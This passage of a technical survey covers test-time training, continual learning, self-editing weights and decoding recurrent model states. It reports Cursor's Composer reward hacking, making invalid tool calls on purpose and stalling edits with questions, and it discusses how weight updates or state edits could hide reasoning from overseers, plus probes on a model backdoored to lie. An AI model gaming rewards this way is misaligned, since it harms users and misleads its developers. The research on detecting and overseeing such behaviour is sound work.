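In a toy experiment with a two-block transformer that had no attention, the updates helped only slightly without the outer loop. With the outer loop and an update after every token, the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

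### Loss up to 128,000 tokens

Tandon and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model first on web text in sequences of 8,000 tokens and then on books at the length they wanted to test. The main comparison is between 3-billion-parameter models trained on 164 billion tokens, using texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every length, and its advantage was as large at 128,000 tokens as at 8,000. The same sliding-window transformer without updates had the highest loss of all the models at 128,000. Models that combined the window with Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet layers also fell behind full attention as texts got longer. Part of their decline comes from the training setup, because batches of very long texts contain fewer texts, which makes the gradients noisier. The comparison did not include a model that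 mixes Gated DeltaNet or a similar layer with full attention, as Kimi K3 does.

TTT-E2E has a small advantage over full attention. At 760 million parameters and 8,000 tokens, its loss was 0.022 lower, so it gave the correct token about 2 percent more probability on average. Most of the advantage comes from the early part of a text, and the two methods are almost equal near the end of the window.

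TTT-E2E already has some of its advantage over full attention in the first thousand tokens, before any update, when the two do the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary weights have to suit every token that might follow, while TTT-E2E's starting weights have to suit only the first batch, since later updates will adapt them to the rest.

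Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, read the same curves less favourably. The gap between TTT-E2E and full attention stays about constant over the first 8,000 tokens, but it should widen if the updates helped the model learn faster from what it reads. They also note that TTT-E2E uses more memory per text at this length, so the comparison is unequal. Their own method pauses the model every 256 tokens to rework its KV cache, and the model's advantage grows as it reads.

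This criticism applies only while all the text so far fits in a transformer's attention window. Beyond 8,000 tokens, the updates clearly help, because a model with the same window and no updates gets much worse. The results therefore support the claim that learning steps can replace attention to distant text for predicting the next word. They are weaker evidence that a model learns more from a text this way than it would with full attention.

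The method's performance in a much larger model is also uncertain. As the team increased model size and training data, its advantage over full attention first shrank, then roughly levelled off above 760 million parameters or 48 billion tokens. The advantage still declined slightly with model size, but the team expects this decline to disappear at larger scale.

### Speed and training cost

TTT-E2E needs the same amount of computation per token however long the text is, because the window has a fixed length and each learning step covers a fixed number of tokens. On one H100 accelerator, it processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention. NVIDIA's blog post *Reimagining LLM Memory* reports a 35-fold speedup at two million tokens, but the tests of prediction quality stop at 128,000.

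The main practical obstacle is slow training on short texts. TTT-E2E trained 1.2 times as fast as full attention at 128,000 tokens, but took 3.4 times as long at 8,000 tokens. Developers do most of their training on short texts, so the slowdown matters more than the speedup. The standard software for fast attention cannot compute gradients of gradients, and a version that could would help. Developers could also train an ordinary transformer first and switch to TTT-E2E for the last part of training. Tandon and colleagues left both options for later work.

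### Why the loss can match while recall fails

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide a short string in a long, unrelated text and ask the model to return it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the simplest version, where the string is a passkey. The second column shows how much of the text fits into an 8,000-token window.

| Text length in tokens | Text inside the window | Full attention | Window without updates | TTT-E2E |
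|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16,000 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 46 |
| 32,000 | 25 | 100 | 26 | 24 |
| 64,000 | 12.5 | 100 | 13 | 13 |
| 128,000 | 6.25 | 99 | 7 | 6 |

TTT-E2E found the passkey about as often as the passkey was in the window, so the learning steps made no measurable difference. The results were similar on two harder versions of the test at 128,000 tokens, where TTT-E2E scored 5 and 3 percent and full attention scored 86 and 64 percent.

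As in the copying experiments, a model can fail at recall and still predict ordinary text well, because few tokens depend on exact recall. Most of what helps to predict a book is less specific, such as its subject, style and recurring names. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on exact recall, and that a model gives the correct token a probability of 90 percent if it has retained the detail and 0.1 percent if it hasn't. Without the detail, the loss on that token rises from about 0.1 to 6.9, but the average over all tokens rises by only 0.007. An advantage of 0.022 elsewhere outweighs that increase, since it is about three times as large.

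The learning steps also favour material of this kind. A ten-token passkey accounts for ten of the thousand terms in a single update, while a character's name may appear in dozens of updates that all push the weights the same way. The outer loop rewards updates only if they help with later text, and remembering a random number would almost never have helped in the books used for training.

Lack of space does not explain the model's poor recall. The eight changing layers of the largest model contain about 346 million 32-bit weights, or 11 billion bits, according to Lee and colleagues' account of the design. The counting argument for fixed-size states implies that 128,000 random tokens need only about 2.2 million bits, so the state is roughly 5,000 times as large as necessary. A different training goal might therefore improve recall a good deal, much as the DeltaNet model learned to copy after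 further training.

Some evidence suggests that better update rules help. A newer 1.3-billion-parameter model in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) scored 43.6 percent on recall-heavy tests, while LaCT, an earlier test-time-training model, scored 36.7 percent. But those tests cut the input to 2,000 tokens, far shorter than the inputs on which TTT-E2E failed.

NVIDIA compares test-time training to changing a person's brain and document search to looking something up in a notepad. The company says the notepad is still useful when details matter, but a person's productivity depends mostly on the brain. An agent built on test-time training would, like a recurrent agent, still need files or a search tool for exact wording, but its weights could retain what it had learned about the general course of a project.

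### Designs that change something else

**Titans** leaves the weights of the main network alone and adds a small separate network as its memory. In this Google design, the memory learns to return the right value for each key, and it changes most when its answer is furthest off. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, call the size of this correction "surprise". Their update is

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*ₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ, with *S*ₜ = *η*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − *θ*ₜ∇ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

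where *M* is the memory network's weights and *α*ₜ sets how much it forgets. The term *S*ₜ carries over part of the previous surprise, so the memory also stores what follows a surprising token. The main result is that Titans found facts in texts of more than two million tokens more accurately than the models it was compared with. This is hard to check. According to *Titans Revisited* (2025), the original paper came without code and left several design choices open, which made its results difficult to reproduce. In Tandon and colleagues' passkey test, a related design with separate memory networks scored 1 percent at 128,000 tokens.

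**In-Place TTT** adds learning steps to existing models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the last weight matrix of selected MLPs as fast weights and updates it every 512 to 1,024 tokens. The learning objective uses the tokens that come next, because a memory that only reproduces the current token does little to help prediction. The model keeps its attention layers and their cache. After further training on about 35 billion tokens, Qwen3-4B with these updates scored 78.7 percent at 64,000 tokens on RULER, the set of artificial long-text tasks, compared with 74.3 percent for the same model given the same training but no updates.

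**TTT-NTP** changes the same matrix but uses a different target. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, train each chosen layer towards the model's internal representation at the next token. The software reads the prompt once, calculates a single correction from at most its last 8,192 tokens, and applies it before the model answers. Average RULER scores rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points in four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

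**Query-only TTT** keeps the whole KV cache and changes how the model searches it. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness of attention that they call score dilution. If 100,000 irrelevant tokens each score 5 points below the relevant one, their small shares add up and leave it only about 0.15 percent of the attention. With a gap of 12 points, it would get 62 percent. The method widens this gap by training only the matrices that produce the queries, in 32 steps on random 128-token passages. The stored keys and values stay valid, so the model doesn't have to read the text again. Qwen3-4B gained an average of 12.6 points on parts of LongBench-v2 and 14.1 points on parts of ZeroScrolls, two collections of long-document tasks. A follow-up, *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), replaces the random passages with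 ones the model selects as relevant.

These 32 steps take about as much computation as writing 8,192 tokens of reasoning, and Bansal and colleagues found that the steps usually helped more. Using them instead of written reasoning makes oversight harder, because changes to weights replace text that anyone can read. Whether such updates could hide reasoning depends on how many consecutive steps of computation they add.

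The reported gains do not always carry over to other tests. Ouyang and colleagues also tried the two competing methods, and query-only TTT changed the average RULER score by between −4.7 and +0.6 points. In-Place TTT scored below the original model in all four cases, by 1.7 to 8.5 points. But further training without any updates also made three of the four models worse, by 4.2 to 7.7 points, so that training explains much of the loss. Feng and colleagues gave both of their models the same further training, so their comparison better isolates the effect of the updates.

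How TTT-NTP calculates its correction matters as much as the target. With a simpler formula, like the one it uses in training, its average score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 59.7 to 12.6 percent, so a badly calculated update can lower the score far more than a good one raises it.

### What the weights store and when they are discarded

A model with TTT-E2E has two temporary stores. The attention window keeps the keys and values of the last 8,000 tokens. The changed weights hold whatever the model has learned from all the text since the session began, mixed together and added to what it had learned before.

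The changing weights of the largest model take up about 1.4 gigabytes, and the cache for its window takes up another 2.7. Lee and colleagues give slightly lower figures because they count in binary gigabytes. The total of 4.1 gigabytes doesn't grow with the length of the text. A cache for full attention in the same model would pass that size at about 12,400 tokens and reach 43 gigabytes at 128,000.

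Unlike Titans, TTT-E2E has no rule for forgetting. What a learning step has stored remains until later steps happen to overwrite it.

An overseer can subtract the starting weights from the changed weights to see how much each number has moved, but this does not show what the change means. As with a Mamba state, anyone who has the starting weights and a full log can rerun the session and get nearly the same weights. The log has to include the model's output, because the model learns from that too. Saving the weights after every batch would also work, but the copies would take up about 177 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens.

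The changed weights are easy to discard, since the operator still has the originals. The published methods mostly do this:

| Method | What changes | Attention cache | When it resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | Last 8,000 tokens | Every text starts from the same weights |
| Titans | A separate memory network | A limited stretch of text | When someone clears the memory |
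| In-Place TTT | One matrix in selected MLPs | Usually the whole text | At the end of each document |
| TTT-NTP | One matrix in selected MLPs | The whole text | After each answer |
| Query-only TTT | The matrices that produce queries | The whole text | The method adapts to one text at a time |

Ouyang and colleagues describe the reset most explicitly, restoring the original weights after each test item. Tandon and colleagues start every text from *W*₀, so nothing carries over between texts in their experiments. They do not say what a company should do when a user's session ends. *ATLAS* (2025), a paper on a related memory design, prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test-time training", because a model typically retains no skill once its memory is cleared.

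However, the operator can choose not to reset the weights, and the method still works. If the operator kept the weights, every user would need a separate 1.4-gigabyte copy, and a server handling many users at once could not share these weights among them as it shares the rest of the model. But keeping them could also make the model more useful. Tandon and colleagues observe that people do not constantly reset their minds, and they cite earlier work on robots in which learning during use helped much more when the researchers left out the reset.

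## Hope, Cursor Tab and learning that persists between sessions

If an operator keeps a model's changed weights after a session, test-time training becomes continual learning. A major obstacle is that learning new things can destroy old abilities.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of old abilities after a network trains on new data. A network keeps all its skills in the same weights, and gradient descent changes those weights to lower the error on the current examples. If a company trains a general model only on legal contracts, nothing in the new data penalises the model for getting worse at chemistry. A delta-rule memory has the same problem on a tiny scale when two keys overlap.

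*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, and stability, the ability to retain old ones. Researchers have tried to improve this trade-off by mixing old examples into the new training data, penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, restricting updates to directions that interfere little with old skills, or giving each new task its own part of the network.

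In experiments that Hou and colleagues cite, language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as fine-tuning went on, and the larger ones lost more. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. Some of the loss can be recovered, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

A developer with access to the original training data can limit forgetting, for example by mixing a small share of the old text into the new and adjusting the learning rate. Models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters trained this way learned new material with almost no loss on the old. But this takes another training run, and the developer then has to test the model again. Developers have therefore usually frozen a model's weights at release and saved new knowledge for the next version. In October 2026, Google Research's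 *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as largely static.

### Nested learning and Hope

A transformer's memory works at two extremes. Attention takes in every new token immediately, while the MLPs, which store much of what the model learned in training, never change after release. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, fill in the range between them. They replace each MLP with a chain of MLPs that change at different rates:

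*y*ₜ = MLPₖ(… MLP₂(MLP₁(*x*ₜ)))

Each block in the chain has its own interval, measured in tokens, after which the software changes the block's weights in one learning step, much as TTT-E2E does after each batch. Suppose three blocks have intervals of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Over a million tokens, the first changes 1,000 times, the second 100 times and the third ten times. The fast block can adapt to the current chapter of a book, while the slow one changes mainly in directions that many thousands of tokens have in common. If new text overwrites something in the fast block, a slower block may still have it.

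Designers can choose how long the fast blocks keep their contents. In one version, a fast block returns to a learned starting point whenever the next slower block's interval ends. In another, the blocks only share a starting point that the slowest level has learned.

Hope combines this chain with a modified version of Titans, Google's earlier design with a separate memory network. Titans uses fixed matrices to turn each token into a key and a value, while Hope uses small networks whose weights also change as the model reads. Other such networks set the learning rate and forgetting rate. Each network also generates the target values for its own updates, so the text influences how the model learns as well as what it learns. A variant called Hope-Attention uses ordinary attention in place of Titans.

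### Hope's results

Behrouz and colleagues trained two versions of Hope from scratch, one with 760 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and one with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table gives scores in percent. The first two rows are averages over standard language tests, and the others measure recall.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tests, 760 million parameters | 50.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
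| Language tests, 1.3 billion parameters | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Extracting facts from documents (SWDE) | 71.4 | 60.8 | 65.9 |
| Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| Passkey in 16,000 tokens | 79.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Long random identifier in 16,000 tokens | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| One of many keys in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

Hope predicts text well and finds a simple passkey, but like other models without full attention, it is far behind the transformer at picking out one item among many similar ones. It is much better than the transformer at state tracking. On parity, it scored 100 percent, while the transformer scored 46.4 percent at best.

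On BABILong, a question-answering test on facts scattered through very long texts, Hope kept a good score up to 10 million tokens, while Titans' score fell quickly after one million. Both models had extra training for this test, and Behrouz and colleagues say that small models can do much worse without it.

To test continual learning, the team converted existing Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters by giving their MLPs different update rates and training the models on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, the models used material in their context to learn to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages they had not seen in training. When an ordinary model studied the languages one after the other, its performance fell back almost to its original level. With three added memory levels, Hope nearly matched the ordinary model's results from studying each language separately. More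 levels generally helped. Updating the slowest block more often made results worse, which fits the idea that slow blocks protect older knowledge.

Hope is still experimental. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) call it a proof of concept in *Introducing Nested Learning*. Google has released no official code or weights, according to *HOPE*, the notes to an independent reproduction with only 30.6 million parameters.

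### The sleep framework

Different update rates postpone forgetting but don't prevent it. In the example with three blocks, all of them change at token 100,000, so no block is left with the old version. The chain also has a fixed number of weights, and new knowledge eventually has to overwrite old. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, therefore pause the model before a block changes and copy what it has learned into a slower block. During this pause, which they call sleep, the model takes in little or no new data. The procedure has five steps:

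1. The software calculates the fast block's next weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small expert, made of two thin matrices, to the next slower block.
3. It trains this expert until the model with the new fast weights behaves like the model before the change. All other weights stay frozen.
4. It applies the new fast weights, clears any experts that earlier sleeps added to the fast block, and switches on the new expert.
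5. The model "dreams", which means that it writes practice texts and learns which ones improve it.

In the third step, the old version of the model acts as teacher and the new version as student. The student learns to give each token the same probability as the teacher, on texts that each model generates. Behrouz and colleagues found that the student then had the knowledge but used it poorly. They added reinforcement learning, in which the student continues passages by the teacher and is rewarded for matching their meaning and wording.

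The experts are small. The added blocks have a dimension of 64, so in a layer 4,096 numbers wide, two such matrices would contain 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 numbers, or about one megabyte at two bytes each. The number of experts is limited because the suggested software reserves space for them at the start and unlocks it gradually.

In dreaming, the model reads a document and writes several texts based on it, using a randomly chosen expert to connect the document with unrelated knowledge. The software selects the texts expected to change the weights most, plus a few at random, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on a test, the model receives a reward for that text. Nobody has to write the training texts, but the developer still needs a test that measures improvement.

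### What the model retained and lost

In one experiment, the model studied short passages and then answered questions about them without seeing the passages again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. SEAL is an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training material.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
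| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep with four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Sleep did best, but the model still got more than half of the questions wrong, even though it had studied passages containing the answers. Dreaming produced most of the gain. Going from one passage to 200 lowered the score by 2.7 points.

The team repeated the test with two new languages. With three consolidation stages, the model did nearly as well in each language as when it had learned that language alone. A model that relied on its context lost most of what it had learned. Ordinary fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting in at least one of the languages.

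Sleep raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 73.8 to 79.2 percent, but only from 68.1 to 69.0 percent on the 2025 edition. Leaving out the added experts lowered both scores by about one point, so the extra capacity contributed little on these tests.

These experiments cover two languages in sequence and 200 passages in a single training run. A model in daily use might sleep thousands of times, and small losses could add up.

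### How Cursor retrains Tab and Composer

Cursor has used a simpler kind of continual learning in Tab, a model in its code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor uses data on which suggestions users accept to train the model.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

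0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and what the user could do next.

Training makes well-rewarded suggestions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version before it can collect data for the next. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model, released in September 2025, made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but saw fewer unwanted ones.

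In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that in each round Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A round takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent and response time fell by 10.3 percent.

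The frequent tests help Cursor catch forgetting before users notice it. The training method may reduce forgetting, because Hou and colleagues report that models tend to forget less when they train on their own current output than on fixed examples.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its rewards (reward hacking). Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer began to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer and fewer edits.

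Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because real users object when a model fails to help them. User objections would plausibly expose broken tools and missing edits, but they would work less well for faults that users like or can't see, such as a security hole in code that runs.

### One model for everyone or one for each user

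Cursor updates its models centrally, so every user of a new version gets the same weights, which stay fixed until the next release. One programmer's sessions make up a tiny part of the billions of tokens used to train each release. Composer can therefore become better at programming in general without retaining anything useful about a particular user's project. For knowledge of that project, it still depends on the files and notes in its context.

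A model that learns separately for each user could retain such details, but for a million users, private copies of the weights that TTT-E2E changes would take up 1.4 petabytes. Small added experts like those in the sleep framework would take up much less.

Testing would also be harder if each copy learned separately, because a million copies could diverge and a dangerous behaviour might appear in only one of them. With central updates, Cursor has one new version to check and can return everyone to the previous one. As an intermediate approach, Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work.

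### A model that edits its own weights

People designed the training program that changes Cursor's models, but in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model decide how to change itself. They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and full attention.

In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice math problems and access to a copy of its weights. At every turn, it could run code to read or change the copy, inspect layer activations, or have the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems. It could run itself only 20 times per session. The software blocked gradients and training programs, so the model had to choose every change by reasoning. The version doing the editing stayed the same throughout.

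In one session, the model noticed that 80.5 percent of its answers hit the length limit, while 96 percent of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal numbers on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction *u* in which they differed. After several failed edits to late layers, it weakened this direction by 5 percent in the two output matrices of layer 8:

*W* ← *W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*

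This raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions in which the software also tested the proposed edit once on reserved problems. The model could submit or withdraw the edit, and it withdrew in five sessions. The best edit raised accuracy on the same 490 problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8 percent. This edit added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. A larger time step normally makes a recurrent state fade faster, as in Mamba, so the edit probably shortened the model's recurrent memory.

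The edited model ran out of tokens less often than the original, which in one example had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit. The gain therefore came at least partly from correcting this failure, and the experiment does not show that a model can store new facts this way. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. The accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions because each submitted edit happened to be better than the one it replaced.

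The model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the copy solved none of the test problems. The model found a weight 1,397 times the typical size for that matrix and capped all extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. Accuracy recovered to 33.0 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought accuracy to 55.0 percent, so the changes to the other 19 lowered it.

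Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4-billion-parameter model added random noise and eventually withdrew its changes. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. A model allowed to edit its own weights can therefore ruin its own performance unless someone keeps the old weights and tests the new ones.

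These edits are unusually easy to inspect because the model wrote short programs and gave a reason for each action, whereas a gradient step can change millions of weights by tiny amounts. An overseer can see exactly what changed but would need tests to see all the effects.

### What is in use, and who can read it

Of these systems, only Cursor's has served customers, and the evidence for that covers just 2025 and early 2026. By November 2026, the models menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and not Composer. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop was still running.

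| System | What it stores | How much | For how long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope (laboratory) | Patterns from the text, in blocks that change at different rates | Fixed by the design | From one short interval to indefinitely, depending on the block | Specialists, in small part |
| Sleep framework (laboratory) | Knowledge copied from faster blocks | Up to the space reserved for experts | Until a later sleep clears the expert | Specialists, in small part; anyone with access can read the practice texts |
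| Cursor Tab and Composer (product) | Behaviour that users reward | Spread over the model's existing weights | Until later updates change it | Specialists, in small part; Cursor has the data and reward rules |
| Self-rewriting (laboratory) | Changes that the model chose | From one matrix direction to a number in every recurrent layer | Until someone restores the old weights | Anyone with the session log can read the edit, but not all its effects |

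All these memories have a limited size, so the counting argument applies to them too, over the model's whole life instead of a single session. A model that learns for years must eventually lose exact details, even if it keeps the skills and plans it uses often.

Reconstructing what a model has learned is also harder if it keeps learning between sessions. An overseer would need the last saved weights and the logs of every session since then, in order. For a Mamba state or TTT-E2E, the starting weights and the log of one session are enough. If many users share the model, the logs include other people's conversations, which the company may have promised to delete.

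## Attempts to read a recurrent model's state

Without complete logs, an overseer has to work out what a recurrent model remembers from the numbers in its state. Researchers can now find single words, facts and instructions in these numbers, mostly in small models. No published experiment appears to have recovered a plan or a long history from a state.

### Saving, comparing and resetting a state

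Software can return a KV cache to an earlier point in the text by dropping the latest entries, but it can return a recurrent state only to a point where it saved a copy. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program that runs language models on servers, saves a separate copy of the state for each draft token when it drafts several possible continuations at once.

Saving K3's recurrent state after every thousand tokens of a million-token session would take about 230 gigabytes. If the model began to behave oddly, an investigator could restart it from successive copies, each with the matching part of the attention cache, to find when the change began. The investigator could also replay the log and compare the resulting state with a saved one. A large difference might mean that the log was incomplete.

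But numerical distance is a poor measure of how differently two states behave. In *Beyond K/V Caches*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted the memory of small Qwen3.5 models, which are hybrids, into a form that a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family could use. In one test, a correction cut the numerical error in the converted recurrent states by 72 percent, yet the large model's predictions moved slightly further from what they should have been. The full method adjusts the conversion according to the large model's output. With it, the large model kept 90 percent of its usual performance on five benchmarks when taking over from a 4-billion-parameter model, and 94 percent with a 9-billion-parameter model.

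A reset has to include every part of the memory. Qwen3.5's recurrent layers also keep a four-token window of recent inputs. Cai and colleagues blanked this window and let the model read on. The model overwrote the window within a few tokens, but by then the damage had spread to the state. Restoring the state then brought the predictions about ten times closer to normal than restoring the window did.

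*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reconstructs prompts token by token from the internal activations of GPT-2 Small, an early transformer. The method uses a separate list of numbers for each token. A recurrent model's final state has no such lists, and the counting argument rules out exact recovery of arbitrary text beyond a certain length.

### Transformer tools on recurrent models

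In 2024, several teams tested whether methods for studying transformers also work on recurrent models. Most of the methods worked, but the teams mainly examined the residual stream (the list of numbers that each layer updates for a token) rather than the state that passes from one token to the next.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three methods on Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and on RWKV, another recurrent family, with up to 7 billion. The first was steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. Steering worked on both families, though often more weakly than on similar transformers. In Mamba, it changed the probability of answers expressing a survival instinct by at most 0.15.

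The second method, the tuned lens, trains a simple translator for each layer to turn that layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

For the third, the team trained Mamba to answer questions wrongly whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, which the model answered truthfully. On hard questions with "Bob", the best probe still separated true from false answers with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of probe scored 0.75 on a comparable transformer. An overseer can therefore sometimes detect that a recurrent model has information that contradicts its answer.

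Paulo and colleagues also steered RWKV by editing its state. They subtracted the state after the model had read "Write in English" from the state after it had read "Use French", and added half the difference to the model's state just before it replied. When asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French. So someone who can edit a saved state can change a model's behaviour without leaving any instruction in the text.

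Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for facts that a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba had learned in training. They ran it on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and saved its activations. They replaced Jordan with Pelé, put back one saved activation at a time and measured how far the probability of "basketball" recovered. Across 400 facts, the activations that mattered most were in the early and middle layers at the last token of the person's name, and in late layers at the end of the prompt. Transformers show the same pattern. The team could also replace a fact by making a simple change to one weight matrix.

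In a transformer, researchers can cut the attention link between two particular tokens and see what the model can no longer do. This method only partly transfers to Mamba, whose layers mix neighbouring tokens and then blend them into the state. Sen Sharma and colleagues could therefore only block a token's influence on all later tokens at once.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared what a 130-million-parameter Mamba and a 160-million-parameter Pythia transformer had learned. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into a few patterns from a large dictionary. Ideally, each pattern, or feature, stands for something recognisable, such as a punctuation mark or a topic. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature that was active on the most similar tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two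 Pythia models trained from different random starts, so changing the architecture made little difference. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as single words or digits.

The team also traced how Mamba continues a repeated pair of tokens. Information about the pair entered the state of layer 17 only when the model read the token after the pair. Someone searching Mamba's state for a trace of a word may therefore need to look at the update for the following token.

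### Decoding the state itself

Koren and colleagues trained small Mamba models to recall key-value pairs. They found no clear pattern in the raw state, but projecting it onto the vocabulary showed a table of the stored pairs. This result comes from one artificial task, where the researchers knew what the state should contain.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, decoded states of models trained on ordinary text. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in the state affect the model's final activations, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

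*J* = average of ∂*z*/∂*s*

Here *s* is the state of one layer and *z* is the sum of the final-layer activations at the current and later tokens. Multiplying a state by *J* and applying the model's output step gives a ranking of words. A high rank means the state makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later.

Wang and Reid prompted a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 for the country north of the state where the Space Needle stands. To reach Canada, the model has to identify Seattle or Washington, neither of which the prompt names. In one layer's recurrent state, the lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 for part of that span. On all six kinds of task they tried, Mamba-2's unspoken intermediate concepts showed up more clearly in the recurrent state than in the residual stream.

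The lens also misses some concepts. Another prompt required the model to work out that emerald is the birthstone for May. The model correctly gave the month's number, but "May" never entered the lens's top 100 for the state. So when a lens doesn't show a concept, an overseer can't conclude that the state doesn't contain it.

Wang and Reid also measured how much of a list the lens could recover. They fed each model 80 words, counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five in any layer, then averaged that count over the last quarter of the list. In a separate test, they planted a concept in the state, supplied the beginning of an answer and checked whether the model named the concept next. For Pythia, they used the residual stream in both tests.

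| Model | Parameters | List words found | Planted concept named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 2.8 billion | 7.5 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 | 2.7 billion | 6.7 | 4 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 | 1.5 billion | 5.9 | 49 of 101 |
| Nemotron-3.5 (hybrid) | 30 billion | 3.1 | 93 of 99 |
| Pythia (transformer) | 2.8 billion | 2.1 | 2 of 99 |

The comparison with Pythia is unfair because the lens did not read Pythia's KV cache, where a transformer stores earlier words. A second way of decoding the states found about 19 words in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, so the counts depend heavily on the decoding method.

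Editing a concept in the state often changed the model's output without changing its reasoning. If an edit changes a question about Einstein's first name into one about Newton's, the answer should be "Isaac", but edited models often just output "Newton". Wang and Reid got the right new answer in 16 of 90 cases when they edited only Mamba-3's state, and in none when they also edited the residual stream.

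In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) examined the updates to a state rather than its whole contents. A Gated DeltaNet layer writes a simple matrix into its state at each token, and Young trained a sparse autoencoder whose patterns have the same form. Some patterns had a recognisable role. One appeared on pieces of newly introduced names, and another on punctuation next to list numbers.

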